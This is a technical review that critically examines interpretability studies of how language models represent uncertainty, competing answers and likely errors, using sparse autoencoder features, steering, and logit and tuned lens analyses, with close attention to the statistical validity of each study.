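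The score would be below zero even if no features were related, so only the gap between the two groups is informative. With 200 prompts, the correlation between two unrelated features varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.07. If these chance correlations follow a normal distribution, 5% of them fall below −0.12. The exact figure will differ because real feature activations are mostly zeros with a few large values.

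In both groups, rivalry was strongest in the early layers and weakened toward the end of the network. At most layers the high-entropy group had the more negative score. Harshavardhan tested the difference with the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be lower than in the other. The difference was significant at layer 0 (p = 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶) and layer 12 (p = 5.8 × 10⁻⁵), but not at the other 11 layers.

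These p-values look overwhelming mainly because the test treats each group's 44,850 correlations as separate observations. The size of the difference can be worked out from the p-values. Take a random pair of features from each group and ask how often the high-entropy pair has the lower correlation. With no real difference the answer is 50%, and for n independent pairs per group it varies by chance with a standard deviation of

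√[(2n + 1) / (12n²)] ≈ 0.0019

or 0.19 percentage points. A p-value of 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶ corresponds to about 10.5 standard deviations, which is 2 percentage points. So at layer 0 the high-entropy pair has the lower correlation about 52% of the time. At layer 12 the same calculation gives 50.8%.

The pairs are also not independent, because each feature belongs to 299 of them and replacing a few prompts would shift thousands of correlations at once. Chance differences between two groups of prompts are therefore larger than 0.19 points, possibly many times larger, and the true p-values are correspondingly larger. A permutation test would account for this by shuffling the 400 prompts between the groups many times and counting how often a difference at least as large as the observed one appears. Shuffling only among questions with the same relation would also remove the effect of relation type.

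Another mismatch is that the Mann-Whitney test compares all the correlations, including the positive ones, while the rivalry score describes only the most negative ones. The groups' rivalry scores are furthest apart at layer 10, but the test finds no significant difference there.

Lieberum and colleagues explain that layer 0 in Gemma Scope is the first transformer block after the embedding, and that the residual-stream SAE reads the vector after that block's attention and feed-forward steps. Harshavardhan therefore misreads the layer numbers in interpreting the layer-0 result as a sign that the embeddings already encode uncertainty, before any attention or feed-forward processing.

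The last token's embedding could not have produced the result. Every PopQA question ends with a question mark, so this embedding is the same in every prompt and can't correlate with anything. The same is true if the prompt continues with a fixed phrase such as "Answer:". Any variation at layer 0 must come from earlier words in the question, such as "director" or the film's title, through a single round of attention. At that depth, the variation is much more likely to reflect differences in wording than doubt about the answer.

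By layer 12 the model has processed the question much further, but it has probably brought few candidate answers to the prompt's last token. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced how the base version of Gemma-2-2B recalls facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. Early layers gather the parts of a name at the name's last token. Later attention heads copy the requested fact from there to the end of the prompt. Two of these heads, in layers 18 and 20, matter for all four kinds of subject. A contest between two retrieved answers should therefore show up mostly after layer 12.

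Ferrando and colleagues also found SAE features active almost only on names the model recognises, and others active almost only on names it does not. These features separate the two kinds of name best from about layer 9 onward. In any set of prompts that mixes familiar and obscure subjects, a "known" feature and an "unknown" feature will correlate negatively, although they do not represent competing answers. Since the entropy split largely separates familiar subjects from obscure ones, such features could account for the small difference at layer 12. Ferrando and colleagues measured them at the end of the name, not the end of the prompt, so this explanation also needs testing.

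### Steering from one rival to the other

The second experiment tested for competition by intervening in the model. From layer 10, Harshavardhan took the 20 pairs with the strongest rivalry. For each pair of features A and B, with decoder directions d_A and d_B, the steering vector is

v = (d_A − d_B) / ‖d_A − d_B‖

Adding v strengthens A and weakens B. Harshavardhan added v, multiplied by 5, 10 or 20, at the last token while the model answered 50 high-entropy questions. For comparison, Harshavardhan did the same with a random direction of the same length.

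At a multiplier of 5, the rivalry directions changed an average of 10 out of 50 outputs (a flip rate of 0.20), compared with 7 (0.14) for random directions. The rivalry direction had the higher flip rate in 15 of the 20 pairs at this multiplier and in 14 at a multiplier of 10, and its advantage shrank further at 20. Harshavardhan calls the effect "real but modest" and concludes that rival features actively compete while the model generates its answer.

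If the two kinds of direction were equally effective, each pair would be like a coin toss. The chance of at least 15 heads in 20 tosses is 2.1%, and doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result the other way gives a sign-test p-value of 0.04. For 14 wins out of 20, p is 0.12. The result is therefore borderline at the multiplier Harshavardhan emphasises and not significant at the next one. Trying three multipliers also gives three chances of a lucky result, so the usual correction would require p to be below 0.017.

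The largest gap for any single pair was 0.16, or eight prompts. With 50 prompts per direction, a gap between two flip rates has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the largest of 20 gaps could easily reach 0.16 by chance even if every pair had a true gap of 0.06.

Even if the advantage is real, it may have nothing to do with rivalry. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pushed the activations of GPT-2, a small older model, along many directions and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. Every kind of SAE feature they tried had more effect than a direction chosen uniformly at random, probably because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a uniformly random direction mostly misses the ones the model uses.

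Lee and Heimersheim therefore recommend a tougher baseline, the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. SAE features sometimes had more effect than this baseline and sometimes less, depending on the SAE's type and sparsity. Harshavardhan's baseline was the rescaled average of ten random unit vectors, which is also a uniformly random direction. The direction between any two SAE features might well have had more effect than that.

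The most informative control would be the difference between two features that are not rivals. A similar control was feasible, since Ferrando and colleagues compared their steering of the same model with ten randomly chosen SAE features. Another result in Harshavardhan's study counts against a special role for rivalry. Among the 20 pairs, those with more negative correlations did not show a larger advantage over the random direction. All 20 had been selected for strong rivalry, though, so their correlations may have varied too little to reveal a trend.

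The pushes were also very small. Ferrando and colleagues used multipliers of 400 to 550, which they say is about twice the length of the residual stream in the relevant layers, implying a length of 200 to 275. If the residual stream at the last token of Harshavardhan's prompts has a similar length, a multiplier of 5 is about 2% of that length and a multiplier of 20 is less than 10%. Sadeghi and Becker's strength of 0.1 is larger than both. Harshavardhan attributes the weaker result at 20 to "high-magnitude perturbations" that disrupt all structure, but a push of this size is unlikely to do that.

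Ferrando and colleagues asked the model for the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player unknown to it, and steered it with the "unknown" feature. At a multiplier of 100, the answer changed only from "Berlin, Germany" to "Germany". At 200, the model replied that it did not have the information. They steered several tokens, so their multipliers are not exactly comparable.

A change from "Berlin, Germany" to "Germany" would count as a flip in Harshavardhan's experiment. Harshavardhan did not check whether strengthening A moved the answer toward what A represents, so the experiment measures flip rate but provides no evidence about targeted success.

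It also cannot show that conflict makes a model resist steering, because all the prompts came from the high-entropy group. Testing for resistance would require applying the same push to low-entropy questions and checking whether their answers change more often, or more often in the intended way. The 14% flip rate for a tiny random push suggests that some high-entropy answers were close to changing anyway, but that also needs a low-entropy group for comparison. The steering was at layer 10, so it does not test whether the correlations at layers 0 and 12 influence the output.

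### A rivalry score for a single prompt

For the third experiment, Harshavardhan devised a score that needs only one prompt, because a correlation across 200 prompts cannot be used to flag one unreliable answer. To compute it, Harshavardhan took the 50 most active features at layer 10, calculated the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of each of the 1,225 pairs, and again used the 5th percentile. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, so a higher score means less rivalry.

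On the 400 questions from both groups, this rivalry score predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.689. Softmax confidence, here the probability of the most likely next token, reached 0.808. With this many questions, the standard error of the rivalry score's AUROC is about 0.03, so the score is clearly better than chance and clearly worse than softmax confidence. Accuracy rose steadily with both scores.

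The single-prompt score in the third experiment differs from the measure in the first. Two features that are never active together can be strong rivals in the first experiment, but they never contribute to the single-prompt score, which compares only features that are active at the same time. The cosines are fixed once the SAE has been trained, so the prompt determines only which 50 features enter the calculation. Once those features are selected, how strongly they are active does not affect the score. Harshavardhan acknowledges that the score is a proxy, but does not report whether questions or groups with strong rivalry on one measure also have it on the other.

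A negative cosine can also be a by-product of how the SAE was trained. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) demonstrates this in a toy model with five known features in a 20-dimensional space. An SAE allowed to use an average of two features per input, which matched the true average, recovered all five exactly. When the limit fell to 1.8, the SAE mixed the features. If two true features rarely occurred together, each learned direction contained a negative component of the other. If the true directions are perpendicular unit vectors a and b, the learned ones look like a − kb and b − ka for some small k, and their dot product is −2k. The negative cosine then reflects which features rarely occurred together in the SAE's training text, and may be unrelated to how the language model handles the current question.

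This leaves open what the score detects, though it doesn't make the AUROC of 0.689 wrong. The most obvious candidate is the type of question, since questions with the same wording will tend to activate the same features. Gemma-3-1B's accuracy was 74.6% on native-language questions and 17.5% on capital-of questions. In a test with equal numbers of each, a score that only told the two types apart would have an AUROC of 0.79. PopQA's mix will be less extreme, because these two accuracies are so far apart, but the AUROC to be explained is also lower.

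Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, propose measuring such effects by estimating how well the question alone predicts errors and subtracting this from the performance of the full predictor. The remainder is roughly what comes from the model's own state of knowledge. Their analysis suggests that many published error predictors rely heavily on the question, and that those predictors do poorly on new kinds of data. A simple version of this check for the rivalry score would compare it with a predictor given only the question's relation, which is one of 16 in PopQA.

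The choice of questions probably raised the AUROC of both scores. Harshavardhan left out every question with an entropy between 0.5 and 0.7 and took equal numbers from above and below that range, which makes errors easier to predict than in an ordinary sample. The comparison does not include entropy as a predictor, although it would have been a natural third one and its values were already available.

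The correctness labels can also be wrong. Harshavardhan counts an answer as right if the reference answer appears in the output. Some PopQA names fit several people, places or works. For example, "In what country is Pierre?" refers to the city in South Dakota, so Mallen and colleagues' scoring marks "France" as wrong. Seo and colleagues point out that many datasets also list only some of the correct answers. A dataset may accept only "physics" as the field of Daniel Bernoulli, who was also a mathematician. Such errors are more common for some relations than for others, so a predictor can also gain accuracy by learning the type of question.

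### The case for the signal

The score needs only a single pass through the model, without repeated sampling or training on correct answers. It also identifies which concepts are competing, so a user could see why an answer looks unreliable. Harshavardhan does not claim that the score beats softmax confidence.

The method takes less computation than semantic entropy, but not less than softmax confidence, which does not need an SAE. Unlike correctness probes, it needs no labels, which is an advantage at least for someone who cannot get labelled answers.

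The rivalry score might still catch errors that softmax confidence misses, because it is computed from layer 10 and softmax confidence is computed from the model's final output. But Harshavardhan tested the two only separately. To test this, one could predict correctness from softmax confidence alone and then from both scores together, on questions not used for fitting, as Li and colleagues did with hidden-state probes. Adding the relation type as a predictor in both versions would show whether any gain from the rivalry score goes beyond recognising the kind of question.

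The most distinctive part of the case for the rivalry score is that it could be interpretable, but so far this is only a possibility. The study identifies its most influential pair as features 10740 and 2786 and does not describe what either represents. Ferrando and colleagues describe a single feature in an older model, Gemma 2B, that is active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. This feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. They needed labelled answers to find it, and they used a different model and different questions, so the figure does not show that their feature is better than the rivalry score. But the feature's meaning is clear enough for a reader to judge whether it makes sense as a warning of errors.

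Rival features can be checked the same way using Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features that shows the text on which each Gemma Scope feature is most active. For a question about a film's director, the most opposed features would be good evidence of competing answers if they represented two different directors. If they represented something like film titles and punctuation, the score would be measuring something other than conflict.

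## Features that track uncertainty and features that track error

Models make more mistakes when they are unsure, so a feature that is more active on wrong answers may only be tracking uncertainty. Patel and colleagues tried to separate uncertainty from error by studying questions a model gets right while unsure and questions it gets wrong while confident.

### Sorting questions by confidence and correctness

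Patel and colleagues gave two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, questions from MMLU, an exam-style test with four options per question. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy over the options as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the middle half. This gives four groups:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Reference group | Higher activation here marks a link to error |
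| Uncertain | Higher activation here marks a link to uncertainty | In neither comparison |

Patel and colleagues compared confident right answers with uncertain right answers, which holds correctness constant, and with confident wrong answers, which holds confidence constant. They applied the Mann-Whitney test to each SAE feature's activation at the last token of the prompt, at every layer. They kept features with p below 0.05 and a higher average activation in the uncertain or wrong group.

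| Feature group | Higher on uncertain right answers | Higher on confident wrong answers | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty features | Yes | No | 700 | 7,766 |
| Error features | No | Yes | 255 | 3,778 |
| Mixed features | Yes | Yes | 102 | 934 |

Patel and colleagues call these groups "pure uncertainty", "pure incorrectness" and "confounded". They measure the strength of each link with Cohen's d, the gap between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. The strongest uncertainty features have a d above 6, so the two groups being compared barely overlap, while error and mixed features are below 0.8. If activations followed a normal distribution, a d of 0.8 would mean that a confident wrong answer has the higher activation in 71% of random pairs. The very large values for uncertainty are partly expected, because output entropy defines the groups being compared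 and the strongest features are in the last third of the network, where the model is close to computing its output.

Llama's uncertain group probably consists mainly of questions on which the model spreads its probability over three or four options. An even split between two options has an entropy of 0.69 nats, below Llama's average of 0.82, so most questions with two competing answers probably fall in the middle half that Patel and colleagues left out.

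### Suppressing one feature at a time

To find out what the features do, Patel and colleagues encoded the activation vector x with the SAE, set the chosen features to zero, and decoded the result. They then added the difference between the modified and unmodified reconstructions to x. The SAE's offsets cancel, which leaves

x′ = x − Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ, over the suppressed features j

where fⱼ is a feature's activation and dⱼ its direction. This removes only the chosen features' contributions and keeps everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Patel and colleagues also checked that encoding and decoding without suppressing anything leaves accuracy unchanged. The formula guarantees this, because the sum is then empty, so the check can only catch programming mistakes.

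Patel and colleagues used the same half of the 14,042 MMLU questions to find the features and to test up to five per layer from each group. Suppressing a single uncertainty feature in Llama's last layer lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, and the largest drop in Gemma was 8.7 points. Only some uncertainty features fit their conclusion that such features are "functionally essential". In Llama, suppressing any one of 63 of the 160 features tested lowered entropy without reducing accuracy. Suppressing all 63 together lowered entropy by 0.38 nats and barely changed accuracy.

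The large losses may also have little to do with uncertainty. A feature in the last layer contributes almost directly to the logits. If its direction raises the logits of some answer letters more than others, removing it will change answers regardless of what else it represents. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty features may also encode properties like a question's subject or difficulty.

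Error features had almost no effect on accuracy. Of the 137 tested in Llama, 68% produced a near-zero change, and the average change was −0.03 points. In Gemma, the average change over 195 features was −0.01 points.

One possible reason is that information about correctness is spread over many features, so removing one leaves the rest in place. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports this pattern in GPT-2, where no single SAE feature explained even 6% of the variation in correctness, while linear probes reading the whole activation vector explained more than 35%.

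Another possible explanation is that statistical association is a poor guide to what happens when someone intervenes on a feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, cite Patel and colleagues' study as an example of choosing features by association. Guo and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that an association-based method ranked first hardly changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing their results, but it agrees with their wider comparison across four models, in which removing features chosen by their estimated effect on the output changed the output more than removing features chosen by rank tests such as Mann-Whitney. Error features may therefore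 be inert because of how Patel and colleagues selected them, and not because they are related to error.

### More certain, barely more accurate

Patel and colleagues then suppressed many mixed features at once, 55 in Llama and 39 in Gemma. They used only features that had lowered entropy without lowering accuracy when removed alone. On the unused half of MMLU, Llama's accuracy rose from 61.91% to 63.01% and its average entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205 nats. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.65% to 67.85% and its entropy fell from 0.529 to 0.278 nats. Suppressing the same number of random active features at each layer, screened in the same way, changed almost nothing.

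Suppression raises the number of correct answers out of 7,021 by 77 for Llama and 14 for Gemma. These are net gains, because suppression can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Llama's gain would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 1,550 answers changed between right and wrong in either direction, and Gemma's only if fewer than about 50 did. Patel and colleagues do not report how many answers changed. However, they also applied features found on MMLU to two other tests, ARC-Challenge and RACE, and features found on RACE to MMLU. Accuracy rose in all six cases, by 0.16 to 0.81 points, so a small real gain is plausible.

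The change in certainty is far larger. After suppression, Llama's average entropy over the four options is 0.205 nats, so its average softmax confidence is at least 85%. (The minimum occurs if the model is evenly split between two options on 30% of the questions and certain on the rest.) Its accuracy is 63%, so it is overconfident by at least 22 points on average. Before suppression, its average confidence was between 45% and 76%, a range that includes its accuracy of 62%.

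A model's entropy can fall without the model knowing more. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Multiplying all its logits by four changes these to about 0.88, 0.11, 0.001 and 0.001 and lowers the entropy from 1.17 to 0.38 nats, but the most likely answer stays the same. Models also have components that act largely on confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 Small that regulate how widely the model spreads its probability.

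Patel and colleagues' comparison of screening rules for Llama's 102 mixed features shows how little the fall in entropy reveals about accuracy:

| Rule for keeping a feature | Features suppressed | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy holds and entropy falls | 55 | +1.10 | −0.62 |
| Accuracy holds | 59 | +1.18 | −0.62 |
| Entropy falls | 86 | −10.78 | −0.60 |

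All three sets made Llama about equally certain, but one of them lowered its accuracy by almost 11 points, which entropy alone would not have shown.

Removing signs of conflict may therefore remove a useful warning. A system that sends high-entropy answers to a human reviewer would send far fewer after suppression, although Llama makes nearly as many mistakes as before. But if suppression lowered entropy on every question and roughly preserved the order of the questions, entropy would still rank risky answers above safe ones, and a lower cutoff would restore the reviews. Patel and colleagues do not report the AUROC of entropy after suppression, which would show how well entropy still separates wrong answers from correct ones.

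Suppressing features can also remove warnings from a model's wording. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested 206 prompts on which a model had correctly expressed possibility. Zeroing the 20 features most specific to possibility made the model switch to confident wording, such as "is" or "did", on every prompt. Halving their activation left 39% of the responses correct, and suppressing random features had no such effect.

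### Predicting errors from three features

Mixed features are more useful for prediction. Patel and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict whether Llama's answer was right. At layer 18 of 32, a classifier using only three mixed features reached an AUROC of 0.787 on the held-out half of MMLU. Output entropy, which needs no trained classifier, did slightly better at 0.805. Harshavardhan's rivalry score also fell short of softmax confidence, by a larger margin. The main advantage of the three features is that they are available little more than halfway through the network. Patel and colleagues did not test whether adding them to entropy improves the prediction.

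Classifiers using the error features performed near chance at every layer, even though Patel and colleagues had selected those features for a link to mistakes. However, they selected the features using only confident errors and tested the classifiers on all errors. They do not report an AUROC within the confident quarter, which would show whether either group of features can detect the confident errors that entropy misses by definition.

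They also used the three-feature classifier to decide when Llama should abstain. It answers only if its predicted chance of being right reaches a cutoff:

| Rule for answering | Share of questions answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 61.9% |
| Predicted chance at least 0.3 | 89.6% | 66.0% |
| At least 0.4 | 76.8% | 71.0% |
| At least 0.5 | 64.4% | 75.9% |
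| At least 0.6 | 52.8% | 81.3% |
| At least 0.7 | 42.8% | 86.6% |
| Llama may choose "I don't know" | 91.2% | 63.7% |

At a cutoff of 0.6, Llama gives 694 wrong answers instead of 2,674, but it also withholds about 1,330 answers that would have been right. The fair comparison with Llama's own choice to abstain is at similar coverage, where accuracy is 66.0% with the classifier and 63.7% without it. The table doesn't include entropy, but entropy has the higher AUROC, so abstaining on high-entropy questions would probably work about as well.

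### How stable the three groups are

The division into groups depends heavily on the entropy cutoffs. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median instead of leaving out the middle half, only 7.5% of Llama's error features (about 19 of 255) kept their label. Most of the others became mixed features. In Gemma, 16.4% of error features kept their label. Mixed features were much more stable, with 90.2% keeping their label in Llama and 63.1% in Gemma.

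Patel and colleagues respond that the stricter cutoffs select the cleanest error features, and that these are the inert ones. But dividing at the median also makes the groups larger, so weaker links become statistically significant. Many error features may already have had a link to uncertainty that was undetectable with the smaller groups. A feature counts as "pure" if one test gives p < 0.05 and the other does not, even when the two links are almost equally strong.

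Testing many features also produces false positives. A feature with no real link to error has about a 2.5% chance of passing a two-sided test in the required direction, so testing some 10,000 such features would produce about 255 error features by luck, as many as Patel and colleagues found in Llama. They say that they tested thousands of features and did not correct for this. *The Confidence Manifold* did, by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of features, and 307 of GPT-2's 24,576 features still correlated with correctness. Real links to error therefore exist, at least in that model, but the counts for Llama and Gemma are unreliable. The effect of suppressing mixed features is much less likely to be due to luck, because it appeared on new questions and suppressing random features did not produce it.

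Entropy is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions because the whole answer is one of four letters. The format also limits the conclusions, because features that have no effect when a model picks a letter might matter when it writes out its reasoning or answers in its own words. Patel and colleagues tested neither case.

### Known and unknown names

The "known" and "unknown" features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B suggest a more specific cause of doubt, which is that the model doesn't recognise the subject of the question. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. The best "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and the best "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

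Ferrando and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned model with these features on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly every question, while strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often. In one example of the latter, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Steering changed whether the model answered but did not add to its knowledge.

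Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the strong steering effect but questioned whether the model normally relies on these features. Ferrando and colleagues' large steering vectors had pushed the features far outside their usual range. Che and Li instead copied a feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matching question about a known one. They measured the result as a share of the natural difference in how often the model abstains:

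share = (rate after copying − rate for known names) / (rate for unknown names − rate for known names)

Suppose a model abstains on 60% of questions about unknown names and 10% of questions about known ones. If copying the feature raises abstention on known names to 15%, it closes 5 points of the 50-point gap, a share of 0.1. Che and Li found a small share for Ferrando and colleagues' features. The same kind of test did detect an effect for a direction that controls refusals, so the method is not simply too weak.

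Their result also bears on the suppression experiments. Zero is an ordinary value for a single SAE feature, so suppressing one is a milder intervention than Ferrando and colleagues' steering. But suppressing 55 features at once may still produce a combination of activations that no real question would produce. In that case, the fall in entropy shows that these features can control Llama's confidence, but not that Llama normally uses them to set it.

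### Kinds of uncertainty in reasoning models

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, define directions for four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. For each kind, they take words that express it, such as "contradictory" and "inconsistent" for conflicting evidence, and words that express certainty. They estimate which direction in the middle of the network makes the model more likely to produce each word later, then subtract the average direction for the certainty words from the average for the uncertainty words. They then make the four resulting directions perpendicular to one another. The method needs neither an SAE nor answers labelled right or wrong.

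Their score, called the U-Lens, is a product:

S = A × H̄

A measures how far the activations at the end of the model's written reasoning lean toward uncertainty on the four directions, and H̄ is the average next-token entropy over that reasoning. Braun and colleagues tested it on three models with 24 to 31 billion parameters, using questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, and length alone had an average AUROC of 0.686. They therefore also compared only answers of similar length:

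| AUROC at similar length | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the output | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.523 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.658 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| Average token entropy (H̄) | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| Lean toward uncertainty (A) | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| U-Lens (A × H̄) | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |

The product outperforms both of its parts on every model, so the activations contain some information about errors that token entropy lacks. The gain over entropy is about 0.02 for Gemma and Qwen and 0.06 for Magistral. Correctness probes did better on the kind of question they were trained on, but again transferred poorly. On Gemma 4, a linear probe's score fell from 0.771 to 0.591 when Braun and colleagues applied it to other question sets.

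The direction for conflicting evidence is the most relevant to internal conflict. To check that the models distinguish this kind of uncertainty, Braun and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts. In one pair, a ledger and an audited statement give different opening balances in the first prompt and the same balance in the second. In Qwen3.5, the average difference in activations between paired prompts pointed toward words such as "controversial" and "contentious". The differences for conflicting evidence, ambiguity and missing information had pairwise cosines of 0.51 to 0.65, so the model only partly separates these kinds of uncertainty.

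Braun and colleagues also steered Qwen3.5 along each direction and give examples in which it answers simple questions hesitantly. They do not report how often this happens or whether it makes answers more accurate. They also do not test how well the conflicting-evidence direction predicts errors by itself, since the U-Lens combines all four directions. Their results are therefore evidence that uncertainty in general predicts errors in these models, but they do not establish how much of its predictive power comes from conflict.

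## Rival answers from layer to layer

The experiments so far mostly examined one layer at a time. A contest between answers might be easier to recognise from how the leading answer changes across layers. For example, one answer might lead in the middle layers, fall behind a rival, and regain the lead before the output. Different sequences of changes can end in the same output probabilities, so tracking them could reveal errors that softmax confidence misses.

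### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the model's unembedding matrix after an earlier layer ℓ instead of the last one:

z_ℓ = U · norm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, norm is the rescaling the model applies just before its output, and U is the unembedding matrix. Softmax turns z_ℓ into the provisional answer the model would give if it skipped its remaining layers. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that later layers may overwrite this answer, and that information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked token.

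The logit lens assumes that every layer represents tokens in the format the output step expects. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this often fails. In more than half the layers of two models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favored some tokens over others by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means that it gave the tokens the model actually predicts 16 to 32 times too little probability on average. Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

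z_ℓ = U · norm(A_ℓh_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ to match the provisional probabilities to the model's final ones as closely as possible. It uses ordinary text and requires no correct answers. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better.

Either lens can track two rival answers through the network. The table shows two invented paths for the question about the letter missing from the state names, where Q is right and X is wrong. Q's share is its probability when the softmax covers only these two letters.

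| Layer | Steady path: Q's lead over X (logits) | Q's share | Contested path: Q's lead over X (logits) | Q's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 0.60 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 24 | 1.5 | 0.82 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| 28 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 2.0 | 0.88 |

Both paths end with Q at 0.88, but the top answer changes four times on the contested path and never on the steady one. The prediction depth, which is the layer from which the final answer stays in first place, is 12 on the steady path and 28 on the contested one.

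### Similar paths for right and wrong answers

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, looked for such differences in five open models, using multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets on subjects such as science, logic and reading comprehension. They applied the tuned lens at every layer and computed softmax over the answer letters alone. For each model, they then averaged the chosen letter's probability at each layer, separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. They did the same for the letters it did not choose.

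On average, the chosen letter's probability rose abruptly at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong. It levelled off somewhat lower for wrong answers, but softmax confidence already measures that difference.

Prediction depth was also similar. For each model on each dataset, Kim and colleagues correlated it with whether the answer was wrong. They report that 97% of the correlations were positive but 80% were below 0.300, but in their table of 85 correlations, 81 (95%) are positive and 58 (68%) are below 0.300. Wrong answers therefore tend to settle slightly later.

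A weak correlation can still help predict errors. The median correlation in the table is about 0.25, which would correspond to an AUROC of 0.64 if right and wrong answers were equally common and their prediction depths followed normal distributions with the same spread. That is not far below the 0.689 of Harshavardhan's rivalry score. Kim and colleagues did not test whether prediction depth adds anything to softmax confidence.

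The study concludes that simple methods may not detect uncertainty while a model is computing its answer. But it used wrong answers as a stand-in for uncertain ones, so its "uncertain" group includes confident errors and its "certain" group includes lucky guesses. It also merged the answer letters the model did not choose into one curve, so a chosen letter at 0.50 with a single rival at 0.48 looks the same as a chosen letter at 0.50 with three others near 0.17. The study is therefore good evidence that errors have no distinctive timing, but weaker evidence about two-way contests.

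Kim and colleagues add that more competent models may process uncertain questions differently, but their evidence compares each model's results across datasets rather than comparing models. The gap in prediction depth between wrong and right answers was larger on datasets where a model had a higher Cohen's kappa (accuracy corrected for chance). This trend was statistically significant for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, just short of significant for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (p = 0.06), and not significant for the two larger models.

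Lucky guesses could produce the same trend. Suppose a model can reliably answer 20% of a set of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest. It gets 40% right, and half of those right answers are guesses, which should follow the same paths as its wrong answers. If it can reliably answer 80%, guesses make up only 6% of its right answers. The gap would then grow with accuracy even if the model processed every doubtful question the same way.

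### Switching between text and image

In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave six multimodal models an image and a text description that disagreed, so the rival answers were known in advance. For example, the image might show a red square while the text said that the square was the color of a morpho butterfly's wings, which are blue. They varied how hard each was to interpret by adding shapes to the image or reasoning steps to the description.

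Zhang and colleagues first measured the entropy of each model's answer with the text alone (Hₜ) and with the image alone (Hᵥ), then combined the two:

relative uncertainty = 2(Hₜ − Hᵥ) / (Hₜ + Hᵥ)

The result is zero if the model is equally uncertain about the text and the image, and positive if it is more uncertain about the text. For instance, entropies of 0.6 for the text and 0.4 for the image give 0.4. All six models followed the text less often as the result rose. A model's balance point is the value at which it follows each source half the time. Zhang and colleagues called a case ambiguous if it lay within 0.5 of the balance point, and clear otherwise.

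They then used a form of the logit lens to count how often the top token switched between the text's answer and the image's answer, ignoring layers where another token ranked first. LLaVA-1.6-7B averaged 1.43 switches in ambiguous cases and 0.71 in clear ones, and the other models also switched more in ambiguous cases. As a control, the researchers made the text describe a different object, as in "The triangle is blue" for a question about a square. LLaVA-1.5-7B then averaged only 0.35 switches, so mentioning another color is not enough to cause many switches.

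This is the most direct evidence that competition between answers can be observed inside a model, but counting how often the lead switches can exaggerate it. A lead that changes from 0.01 to −0.01 logits counts as much as one that changes from 5 to −5. In ambiguous cases, the two answers stayed almost level for many layers, so very small changes were enough to reverse their order. The logit lens could also cause some reversals if it slightly favors "red" at one layer and "blue" at the next.

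Reversals are also common in ordinary processing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer tends to undo part of what the one before it added. When two answers are nearly tied, this alone could change which one ranks higher.

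Zhang and colleagues recorded which source a model followed, but not whether switching predicted a wrong answer. Switches become more common when a task gets harder, even without contradictory sources. *What do your logits know?* (2026) applied the tuned lens to yes-or-no answers about images and found more switches between "yes" and "no" when the image was noisier or the object less prominent. Frequent switching may therefore indicate weak evidence for either answer rather than strong evidence for both.

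### Predicting errors from the shape of the path

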